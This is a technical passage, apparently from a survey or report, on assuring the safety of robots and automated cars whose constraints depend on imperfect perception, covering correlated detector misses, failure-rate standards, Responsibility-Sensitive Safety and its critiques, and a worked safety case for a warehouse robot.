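The certificate depends heavily on whether a second image can reveal hazards the detector missed in the first. A detector that misses 15% of hazards in a single image will miss only 2.25% in both of two images if its misses are independent. It will still miss 15% in both if the misses depend entirely on the scene, so that, for example, it never detects a sign behind a glass door.

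Most real detectors probably lie between these extremes. The middle column of the table assumes that the detector always misses in a tenth of scenes and that its misses are independent in the rest. The overall miss rate for a single look is still 15%.

| Looks | Independent misses | A tenth of scenes always defeat it | The same scenes always defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 10.3% | 15% |
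| 3 | 0.34% | 10.0% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 10.0% | 15% |

Further looks quickly remove errors caused by bad luck, but not those caused by hard scenes. The reserve γ covers the hard scenes, so it must be at least as large as their true share. In the middle column, γ would have to be 10%, which is CORE's entire budget.

Ravichandran and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the model always fails in some contexts and works perfectly in all the others. If those failures accounted for the entire 25% allowance for misses, the certificate would be δ = γ = 0.25. The same test result therefore supports a failure bound of 10% or 25%, depending on an assumption about correlation that can't be checked with 100 separate images. A better calibration set would contain several images of each approach to a hazard, taken at the same intervals the robot would use, so that testers could count how often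 the model misses the hazard in every image of an approach.

Adding a second model instead of a second look raises the same question. Let q be the probability that each model misses a hazard, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Both miss it with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each of two models misses a sign with probability q = 15%, both miss it with probability 2.25% when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 8.6% when ρ = 0.5. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that defeats two protections meant to be independent. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 deals with such failures in hardware. Contamination, overheating or a short circuit could disable two control channels at once, so designers score their countermeasures out of 100 and need at least 65 points. Two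 vision-language models can run on separate computers with separate power supplies and still overlook the same sign, because they learned from similar pictures.

### Failures per trip and failures per hour

CORE's δ is a probability per trajectory, while standards for machine controls use rates per hour. If a trip takes five minutes and fails with probability 10%, a robot that drives continuously makes 12 trips an hour and has 1.2 failures an hour on average. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists level d as at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. The robot's failure rate is more than a million times that upper limit.

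The comparison is useful as a warning about scale, but the two figures measure different things. The standard's figure is the rate at which the safety-related part of a control system fails dangerously, for instance when a stuck relay can no longer cut the power. Such a failure need not hurt anyone if nobody is near the machine. CORE's figure is an upper limit on how often the robot enters a region it should have avoided, whatever the cause. The conversion also assumes that every trip carries the full permitted risk, although many trips through a hospital involve no hazard.

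The causes also differ. According to IFA, the hourly figure depends on component quality, circuit structure and how effective the self-tests are. Systematic faults, which include software and logic errors, are part of a system from its design onwards, and designers take measures to avoid and control them. A vision-language model that overlooks a sign has no broken part, so its misses resemble systematic faults more than failures of worn relays. IFA adds that a control system reduces risk only "if the safety function was correctly defined from the outset", which a perceived safe set can't ensure.

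*Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports that the current edition calls the hourly figure an "average frequency" rather than a probability, and that its software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) offers more flexible formulas for the same figure, based on Markov models, which describe how a system moves between working and failed states. According to ISO's description of the draft, these models assume constant failure rates. That assumption does not hold for a perception model, whose failure rate can change with the robot's surroundings, for example when the robot turns a corner.

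A manufacturer could therefore build the filter's computer and brakes to level d and still have a robot that drives through water several times a day. The hardware would contribute less than 10⁻⁶ an hour to the combined risk. Moving from level d to level e would not noticeably reduce that total, and the money would be better spent on perception.

Low rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a robot completes n independent trips without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability per trip is about 3/n. The table applies this bound to five-minute trips.

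| Failures per trip | Failures per hour | Failure-free trips needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 0.12 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.012 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 0.0000083% | 10⁻⁶ | 36 million | 342 years |

A fleet of 100 robots that drive 20 hours a day could complete the test in the last row in just over four years. A single failure would extend the test, and the results might not apply to a new version of the vision-language model. Developers can test a detector on recorded images much faster than they can drive a robot, but they need a model of what happens after a miss to convert the detector's miss rate into a failure rate for the robot.

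### From a missed object to a collision

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, provide such a model for automated cars. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision.) A perception error causes a collision only in a potentially dangerous situation, such as when the car in front is braking. For each type of error, they multiply the error rate by the probability of being in a situation where that error is dangerous, and then add the products:

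collision rate = Σ (rate of errors of type t) × (probability of a situation in which type t is dangerous)

One type of perception error makes the world look more dangerous than it is, such as a ghost obstacle. These errors can cause a rear-end collision, but in the motorway traffic the team studied, a one-second false alarm would do serious harm only if the car behind was within 20 m at 130 km/h. The team therefore concentrated on missed vehicles.

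From 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, they estimated that a car spends 19.9% of its time in situations where missing another vehicle would be dangerous. A target of one severe collision per million hours therefore allows the perception system to miss a vehicle about five times per million hours. That collision rate is about an eighth of the human average they calculate for German motorways.

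Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, from a detector's measured errors to a collision rate. An academic laser-based detector, tested on 1.4 hours of driving data, had three serious misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second", but its figures give an hourly rate) and a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once gives a collision about every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that they treat every frame as a new situation and that the duration of an error matters in practice.

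The multiplication assumes that perception errors are independent of dangerous situations. Heavy rain could break this assumption, since it can both hide the car in front and make its driver brake. In the worst case, every miss happens at a dangerous moment, and collisions are five times as frequent as calculated. A developer who can't justify independence can use the error rate as an upper bound on the collision rate.

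The same chain applies to a robot with a perceived safe set. Suppose a hospital robot comes across a wet patch once every two hours, its nominal path crosses the patch in 30% of cases, and its detector gets two looks. If each look independently has a 15% chance of missing the patch, the robot drives into water about once in 300 hours. If both looks always fail in the same scenes, it does so about once in 44 hours. The hospital can lower either rate without improving the detector, for example by having cleaners mop when the robot is not running.

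### Weighting errors by their consequences

CORE's δ gives every violation the same weight, so crossing a lawn uses as much of the risk budget as driving off a kerb. Residual risk also includes severity. Suppose a robot is equally likely to overlook a staircase and a puddle, but falling down the stairs does a hundred times as much harm. Halving how often it misses the staircase then reduces expected harm fifty times as much as never missing a puddle.

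Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, build this idea into training. For a given controller, they calculate the future risk from a perception error e in state x, with an adjustable emphasis on the worst outcomes. They add this risk to the ordinary training loss, so that the network learns to avoid dangerous errors even if it makes a larger number of harmless ones. They also collect more training data in states where an error would raise the risk most.

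The simplest example is a motor that has to keep a pendulum upright using camera images. When the pendulum leans, an error that makes it look upright is worse than an equally large error that makes it look more tilted, because the controller applies no correction when the pendulum looks upright. With the risk term, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 234 without it. In a separate test with only 50 training images, choosing them by risk raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500. For a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft, the method reduced the collision risk by up to 37%.

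This approach determines where to focus effort but doesn't limit the total risk, and the designer has to specify in advance which outcomes to penalize. The aircraft's state includes whether another aircraft is present. Missing one therefore carries a penalty that training can reduce, while missing a hazard that nobody has listed carries no penalty.

### Spending a risk budget over time

A bound for a single trip also has to fit into a working day. If a hospital accepts a 10% chance of one violation in an eight-hour shift, and the robot makes 96 trips in that time, the union bound allows about 0.1% per trip. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, write such limits as interval risk bounds:

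P(collision within T steps) ≤ ρ₀ + βT

Here ρ₀ is a fixed allowance, and β (δ in the paper) is an allowance that the robot gains at each step. A limit on a single task uses only ρ₀, and a limit on a long-running service uses only β.

A common way of planning, which gives each plan a share of the risk budget in proportion to its length, can greatly exceed that budget. Suppose a robot may take a 1% risk over 1,000 steps and always plans 20 steps ahead. Each plan is then allowed 20/1,000 of the total, or 0.02%. But the robot carries out only the first step of each plan before it makes a new one. If every plan puts its whole allowance into the first step, the robot takes a 0.02% risk 1,000 times, which adds up to 20%.

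Huang and colleagues prevent this with a running risk budget. The software adds β to the budget at every step and subtracts the risk of each action it carries out, including the risk of an emergency stop afterwards. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle stops. The proof adds up the risks with the union bound, so the risks need not be independent. The method requires correct probabilities for what other vehicles will do, and it counts a stationary vehicle as safe. A robot that has overlooked a wet patch would calculate no risk for driving through it and would subtract nothing from its budget.

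*Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control* (Renganathan, Safaoui and colleagues, 2022) sets a separate risk limit for each time step. Its planner allows for correlation between disturbances to the motion and errors in the measurements, which many methods ignore for simplicity. It enforces the limit for the worst distribution with a given mean and spread, rather than assuming that errors follow a bell curve. But the method assumes that the perception system has recognised every obstacle and measures its position with some noise, so it doesn't account for missed obstacles either.

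*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents a later method that gives perception its own explicit share of the risk. The perception component uses conformal prediction to return a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. A shield, the equivalent of the safety filter for robots with a finite list of actions, permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. The paper applies this method to aircraft that use cameras to taxi.

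The perception guarantee applies to each observation separately, and the paper calls the resulting safety local. The paper also bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, but only for agents with perfect perception. A designer could use the union bound to extend the perception guarantee to a run of 100 observations, but keeping the chance of any miss to at most 10% would take 99.9% coverage per observation. Higher coverage makes the sets larger, so the shield can permit fewer actions. With 95% coverage, the union bound on the chance of any miss would be 500%, which gives no guarantee.

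## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a precedent

Well before roboticists began taking constraints from vision-language models, developers of self-driving cars had a safety proof that depended on perception. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with a proof that a car following them will not cause a collision. Other researchers have since examined how perception errors affect the proof, and several have tried to repair it.

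### What RSS promises

A car that follows RSS can still be in a collision. If it is surrounded by vehicles on a busy motorway, it cannot avoid one that steers into it. RSS therefore builds on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns that duty into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

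Mobileye wanted a proof because testing alone would take too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and its paper sets a target a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean driving them all again.

The proof assumes that other road users behave reasonably. The car in front brakes no harder than a set limit, and vehicles hidden behind a building approach no faster than a set speed. The paper proves that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules. It proposes that regulators choose the limits, because the limits determine how cautious the car is. With no limit on the front car's braking, for example, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

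### The safe following distance

The first rule requires a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at bᵣ or more, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

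Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bᵣ = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m. When the gap falls below this, the rear car must make what the paper calls the proper response, braking at bᵣ or more once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous period begins with a gap just large enough for the response to work, so it ends without a collision, and the next one begins in the same way.

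Suppose the rear car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20 m/s. The formula then gives a minimum gap of about 35.1 m, so the rear car can satisfy the rule using the measured speed while driving 5.3 m too close. At these speeds, every gap between 35.1 m and 40.4 m belongs to Ŝ but not to S. If the gap is 35.1 m, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, and the rear car accelerates for the full response time, the rear car hits the front car at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h).

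At around 20 m/s, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated safe gap by about 2.5 m, and underestimating the car's own speed by 1 m/s shortens it by almost 6 m. Each metre by which the car overestimates the actual gap requires another metre of margin. If the errors have known bounds, the car can add enough margin to cover them.

### Sensing errors in the original paper

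Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say their proof covers the car's decisions, and acknowledge that the car could still cause an accident through a hardware failure, a software bug or a sensing mistake. They list four kinds of sensing mistake: missed objects, ghost objects, inaccurate measurements, and errors of meaning, such as misreading the colour of a traffic light.

The RSS paper argues that ordinary measurement errors should affect comfort more than safety, because a car that drives comfortably usually keeps well clear of the minimum gap. In its example, a car that stays 50 m behind another would have almost 10 m to spare. But a small error can still lead to the wrong decision. If a stationary vehicle is 150 m ahead and the system misplaces it sideways by 5 m, the error is only about 3.3% of the distance. Yet the system could mistake a vehicle in the car's lane for one at the side of the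 road, and the car would fail to brake. The paper therefore proposes measuring sideways position relative to the lane.

For mistakes that affect safety, the target is at most one per billion hours. The car would have three sensing subsystems based on different technologies, and would treat a situation as safe only if at least two of them did. Let p be the highest probability that any one subsystem misses a danger in an hour, and assume that false alarms are no more likely than that. Let c be a factor such that two subsystems make the same mistake at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The majority can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most 3cp². False alarms have the same bound, which gives a total of

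P(safety-critical mistake) ≤ 6cp²

With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers could test each subsystem on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

That saving depends on c. If c is 2, the bound exceeds the target, and if the subsystems always fail together, c is 1/p and the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵. Two independent subsystems would miss the same danger only about once in ten billion hours, so finding no joint miss in 100,000 hours of recordings provides almost no information about c. The paper instead argues from physics that the subsystems should make different errors. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, but the camera tends to miss objects and the laser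 tends to report objects that aren't there. These reasons are plausible, but they do not give a value for c.

### Ice, brakes and a missing case

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, accept the physics behind RSS but question whether a car can determine the values RSS requires. Their criticism comes from inside the project, since Weast worked at Intel, which funded the research.

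Koopman and colleagues first found that the distance formula does not cover every case. It compares where the two cars stop, which is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed minimum, as the 2017 proof assumes. If the rear car instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the rest of the example unchanged, the formula gives a negative number and so permits a gap of zero. But the rear car gains on the front car during the response time and for a moment afterwards, so it would hit the front car even though its calculated stopping point is further back. Their extended formula requires a gap of 1.9 m.

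The braking values are harder to correct. New brakes or tyres may let the front car stop faster than the model assumes, and worn tyres or a splash from a puddle may weaken the rear car's brakes. Slopes and bends also reduce the available braking force, and the front car may be on a cleared track while the rear car is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 m/s for various combinations of braking values, expressing braking as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

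| Rear car can brake at | Front car can brake at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | More than 1 g | 727.2 m |

A car that always kept the largest gap would be impractical on a dry summer day. A less extreme "worst case" would make the car practical, but the proof would then rest on a value that is only probably right. Koopman and colleagues also reject feeding probability distributions into the formula, because that could remove much of the benefit of a proof.

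The paper proposes dividing the car's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to drive) into many smaller regions, such as dry, flat roads or icy hills. Each region has its own limits and its own proof, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The car can also use prior knowledge. In near-freezing weather, it might switch to an ice region before it reaches a bridge, and if a ball rolls into the street, it might slow down in case a child follows. The paper leaves the mathematics of the switching to future work.

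It is then uncertain whether the car has chosen the right region. If it keeps the 40.5 m gap for a dry road when its own tyres are on ice, it may be more than 650 m too close. No plausible error in measuring the front car's speed would have so large an effect. RSS therefore faces a milder form of the problem of choosing the right rule, even though its formula never changes.

### Allowing for uncertain perception

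Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that developers should count a sensing error as a failure only if it stops the car from following RSS. Missing an object 50 m from the side of the road would not count. In the earlier example, measuring a speed as 22 m/s instead of 20 m/s matters at a gap of 38 m but not at 60 m. This criterion is more informative than average detection accuracy because it relates each error to what the car does.

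Weast also suggests adding distance to allow for known sensor errors, and using two independent sensing channels, one with cameras and one with radar and laser scanners. He supposes that each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and multiplies the rates to get one joint failure in 100 million hours. As in the 2017 paper, this result depends on the channels failing independently. He calls it 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours gives a factor of 2,000.

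Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) build perceptual uncertainty into the RSS rules in *PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety). Ordinary RSS assumes perfect perception, as Czarnecki explains in slides about the method, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*. In PURSS, perception supplies a set of credible states instead of a single estimate, and the car may take an action only if it is safe in every one of them.

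Czarnecki's example requirements include measuring the distance to a vehicle in front to within 25 cm and its speed to within 0.5 m/s. For two cars at 20 m/s, assuming the worst state within these errors raises the required gap from 40.4 m to 41.9 m. If the system detects only that something is blocking the lane, it has to allow for a stationary obstacle, and the gap rises to 65.4 m. A vague description of the obstacle is therefore acceptable as long as it is true, because the car can keep further away.

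Deciding whether anything is blocking the lane is more critical than telling a moving vehicle from a static obstacle, and Czarnecki assigns the first decision a risk level of 10⁻⁹ and the second 10⁻⁴. He concludes that machine learning could not yet be assured to the level that collision avoidance requires and was more useful for reducing risk further ahead. The slides date from about 2019, and perception has improved much since, but better detection does not by itself provide evidence for a rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

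*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) takes the probabilistic approach that Koopman and colleagues wanted to avoid. It chooses a safety distance that keeps the probability of needing a larger one below a threshold. This lets the designer set an explicit limit on risk, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

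A designer can also use software to repair the controller. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) starts with a controller whose safety proof assumes perfect measurements. The software adds a second copy of the state to the model, so that the true and perceived values can differ by up to a stated amount. It then looks for actions that are safe for every true value consistent with the perceived one.

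The paper's example is a pool that has to stay between 30°C and 40°C. If the thermometer reads 29°C, the original controller may heat the water by 11°C. But if the thermometer can be off by up to 3°C, the water could already be at 32°C and would end up at 43°C. The repaired controller may heat it by 4°C to 8°C, which is safe for any true temperature from 26°C to 32°C. If the error could exceed 5°C, no single change would be safe for every possible temperature, and the designer would need a better thermometer or a wider permitted range.

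### Formal proofs and standards

The original RSS paper states its rules using equations of motion and proves them by hand. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the logic more explicitly. Each rule has a response and a condition, such as a minimum gap, that the car can check from present values. A car that starts the response while the condition holds must not collide, and the response must follow the five principles because other drivers' safety depends on that. Each car's proof therefore assumes what the other cars' rules guarantee, much as in the contracts between perception and control.

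Other researchers have formalised parts of RSS with different tools. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, without the equations of motion. Such work can expose a missing assumption or a gap in a proof, but it cannot detect that a sensor has misread a speed.

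Hasuo also points out that each rule covers only one driving scenario and that compiling a complete list would take enormous effort. He suggests using the available rules in a safety architecture. A complex controller drives the car until a rule's condition is about to fail, and a simpler one then carries out that rule's response. In scenarios that no rule covers, the complex controller drives on a best-effort basis, without a safety proof.

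The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, was an attempt to agree on the assumptions. It sets out the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must take into account, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not require RSS or set the numerical limits. A shared list helps regulators and manufacturers discuss the same premises, but these premises are about how others behave, and a car must also perceive that behaviour correctly.

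Perception testing was less settled. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for it. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures of vehicle electronics, relies on engineers being able to specify every function, which they cannot fully do for perception. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for the rates of missed and ghost objects but leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer.

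### Where the precedent holds and where it breaks

A robot that gets its safe set from a perception model can obey its constraint exactly and still be unsafe, like the car that misread 20 m/s as 22 m/s. The repairs for measurement errors also apply to such a robot, and developers can judge errors by whether they change what the robot is allowed to do.

But RSS has a fixed, published rule, so after a collision an investigator who knows the true speeds can put them into the formula and find that the gap should have been 40.4 m. A vision-language model may write the rule as well as perceive the scene. If it omits a rule about wet floors, an investigator who gives the filter perfect measurements will still find that the robot complied with every constraint. Weast's test would also miss the omission, because overlooking a puddle does not affect compliance for a robot whose only rule is to avoid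 collisions, and so would not count as a sensing failure.

| | RSS | Rules written by a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| When people can review the rule | Before the car drives | Often only after the model has produced it |
| Typical input | Distances, speeds and lanes | Objects, their meaning and their location |
| Effect of an error | Often a gap that is too short by a calculable amount | Possibly a missing rule, which no margin can replace |
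| Several constraints at once | Definitions chosen to avoid contradictions | Possible conflicts that nobody has checked |

Mobileye designed RSS to keep its rules from contradicting one another. RSS places an upper limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle, and the car satisfies them all by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an extra rule that seems helpful, telling a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind, could contradict the need to brake for the car in front. A model that writes rules one scene at a time could easily introduce such a contradiction.

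Redundancy is also harder to achieve, because neither radar nor a laser scanner can confirm that water will damage a laptop. RSS can also rely on other drivers, who have their own duty of care, whereas a robot carrying water over a laptop has nobody else to prevent the damage.

RSS also depends on interpreting the scene correctly, so the contrast is only partial. A car that misreads a traffic light or mistakes the priority at a junction may apply the wrong part of the model, and the safe gap between cars on an icy road depends on recognising the ice. But people have written and checked the RSS rules beforehand, so perception only has to determine which of them apply.

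A robot's designers could copy that arrangement. A hospital might publish a list of rules, each with a fixed distance and a tested response, and use the vision-language model only to identify which rules apply to a scene. When the model's output was uncertain, the robot would follow the strictest rule that might apply, as a car does when its sensors cannot establish whether an obstacle is moving. CORE partly follows this approach, since it limits its model to four spatial relations but not to a fixed list of objects. A closed list would let engineers check the rules for conflicts before the robot runs, but the robot would lose the model's ability to recognise dangers nobody had foreseen.

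## How an assurance argument should state the result

A warehouse that buys a robot whose safe set comes from a perception model may receive a theorem about the filter, test scores for the model and a log of response times. An assurance argument, also called a safety case, is a structured argument from such evidence that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. A well-written one also shows what nobody has proved or tested.

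### The parts of the argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with separate boxes for claims, strategies, evidence, context and assumptions.

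| Part | Its role | Example for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could turn out to be false | The robot stays out of areas closed off by cones |
| Context | The conditions to which the claim applies | One hall, lights on, speeds up to 0.5 m/s |
| Assumption | A statement the argument uses without supporting it | Staff close off areas only with standard cones |
| Strategy | The way a claim splits into sub-claims | One sub-claim for each step from image to motion |
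| Evidence | The facts behind a sub-claim | Results of 300 approaches to cones |
| Defeater | A reason the claim could be false | Low sun through the loading door hides the cones |

A defeater can also weaken the link between evidence and claim. If the warehouse polishes its floor after the 300 approaches, the results are still accurate but may no longer apply. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the context, for example by keeping the robot away from the loading door in the evening. The document should keep any unresolved defeater as an open doubt.

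*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) follows a rule suggested by the computer scientist John Rushby. Every internal step of the argument should be a deduction, and generalising from tests should happen only at the lowest level, where evidence supports a claim directly. If all the lowest claims are true, the top claim must then be true, so reviewers can concentrate on the lowest claims.

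### A worked argument for a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through one hall at up to 0.5 m/s and takes velocity commands. The operator's hazard analysis produced four rules, which keep the robot out of coned-off areas, wet floors marked by signs, the loading ramp and the battery-charging bay. A vision-language model selects which of these rules apply to the scene. A separate laser scanner stops the robot for people and vehicles, and needs its own assurance argument.

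The top claim is that, on all but an agreed share of trips, the robot stays in S, the set of states that the four rules allow. Five sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Status | Who monitors it in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rules cover the identified hazards, and the model selects every rule that applies | Coverage reviewed, completeness of the hazard list assumed, selection tested | The site's safety manager, through inspections and planted signs |
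| 2. Each marked region, with its margin, covers the area that the rule forbids | Tested against surveyed positions | Maintenance staff, with a fixed target of known position |
| 3. Updates arrive before the robot can reach a hazard that is not yet on its map | Delays tested, stopping distance calculated, stationary hazards assumed | The robot's software, with a clock that starts when the camera takes the image |
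| 4. An available command always satisfies the filter's constraint | Proved for the robot model while the robot is in Ŝ, brakes tested | The robot's software, which stops the robot if the solver fails or the wheels do not follow the command |
| 5. The filter keeps the robot in Ŝ | Proved if the theorem's premises hold, code tested | The robot's software, which checks that ĥ is zero or more |

The deduction that joins them is short:

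Sub-claims 1, 2 and 3: every state in Ŝ that the robot can reach before the next update is in S

Sub-claims 4 and 5: the robot stays in Ŝ

Therefore the robot stays in S until the next update

The same reasoning applies after each update, as long as the update leaves the robot inside the new Ŝ. The first trip of the day also needs a safe starting point, such as a parking bay that staff have checked. Some sub-claims rest on tests and can each fail on some trips, so the agreed share has to cover the sum of those failures.

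Defeaters are easiest to find by checking one sub-claim at a time. For example, a contractor might close an aisle with red tape, which no rule covers, and this would defeat sub-claim 1. A knock that turns the camera by 2° shifts objects 5 m away by 17 cm sideways on the map, which defeats sub-claim 2 if the margin is only 10 cm.

With CORE's average latencies, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s can travel up to 4.9 m from when a hazard enters the camera's 7 m range until the robot stops. If the model runs on a shared server and takes twice as long at shift changes, that distance grows to 9.3 m, beyond the camera's range, and sub-claim 3 is false. The laser scanner has to handle a pallet dropped on the robot's route. But if the model maps a nonexistent hazard under the robot's wheels, this defeats sub-claim 4, because the robot is then outside Ŝ and the proof that it can always stop applies only inside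 Ŝ.

Sub-claim 5 has a defeater that its monitor cannot detect. If a wheel slips on dust and the position estimate drifts, the software may compute a positive ĥ while the robot is outside Ŝ. The monitor needs a position measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as one from markers on the racks.

### From a detection score to a claim about the robot

A high detection score does not by itself support the top claim about the car's safety. Salay and colleagues found that published safety cases for automated cars often left out the argument linking the two. One template they discuss includes a sample claim that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a claim that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. It gives no argument for how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

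Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, provides that step. Its top claim puts an upper limit on the probability that a perception error causes the car to crash, assuming all other components work as designed. The developer then lists hazardous misperception patterns, each pairing a driving scenario with the error sequences that would cause a crash in it. For a car waiting to turn left, a sequence might be several images in which the detector misses an oncoming vehicle or misjudges its speed.

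For each pattern, the argument needs limits on how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur and how often a crash follows. It also needs a guarantee that the patterns cover every dangerous sequence. The template breaks the error rate down by conditions that affect perception, until it reaches per-image error rates that a tester can measure.

For the warehouse robot, miss rates per image are not enough, because the model's misses may cluster within the same approach to a hazard. The evidence for sub-claim 1 should therefore use miss rates per approach.

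The guarantee that the patterns are complete is the hardest part to support. For a robot that has to recognise hazards of any kind, this guarantee again depends on a complete list of hazards, and *The missing link* provides no alternative to such a list.

### Monitoring the premises

NVIDIA describes a warehouse design, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, that monitors some of these premises. It uses fixed cameras in the building to influence what robots and forklifts may do. One component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. Another discards events that arrive too late. If image quality drops, for example because a light fails, the system falls back on the vehicle's onboard safety functions.

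These monitors would support parts of sub-claims 2 and 3. They would probably not catch a hazard that the detector misses in a clear, ordinary image, because nothing about the image is unusual. That gap matters in NVIDIA's example of an automated forklift loading a trailer. The onboard safety system often stops the forklift because it mistakes the trailer's walls for obstacles, so the blueprint mutes that system while the cameras detect no workers in the loading area. If the cameras missed a worker, the muted system would not protect that person. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the concept, but NVIDIA's description does not include the rate of missed workers, on which the assurance argument for such a forklift would depend.

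Warehouse staff can monitor what the software cannot, for example by putting a cone or sign at a random point on the robot's route ten times a day and recording whether the robot responds. After 30 working days, they have 300 trials. If the trials are independent and the robot responds every time, the results support a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. These trials check only the hazards on the list. Finding new ones takes inspections and near-miss reports from people who work in the hall.

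The model can also change while everything else stays the same. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the owner cannot assume that the configuration in the safety case is still in use. The operator can run a fixed version on its own computer, or repeat the tests before a new version controls a robot.

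### Wording the claim

The proof and the test results need separate sentences, because a theorem stays true in every building and a test result does not. The formal claim could read:

> The robot stays in Ŝ if it starts there, the errors in its motion model and position estimate stay within the bounds the filter allows for, every update leaves the robot inside the new Ŝ, and some available command always satisfies the barrier condition. The robot also stays in S if every state it reaches is in S.

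The claim about the warehouse, with invented figures, could read:

> In hall A, with software version 4.2, under the listed lighting and at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the robot stays within the areas that the hazard analysis of 1 September 2026 permits on at least 99% of trips of up to five minutes. This estimate has 95% confidence and is based on 300 representative trips without a violation. It does not cover hazards missing from the analysis, and it no longer applies if the model, the camera or the layout of the hall changes.

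Anyone who sees the robot in a coned-off area has evidence against the second claim. No number of such incidents would refute the first, because each would show only that one of the claim's conditions was false.

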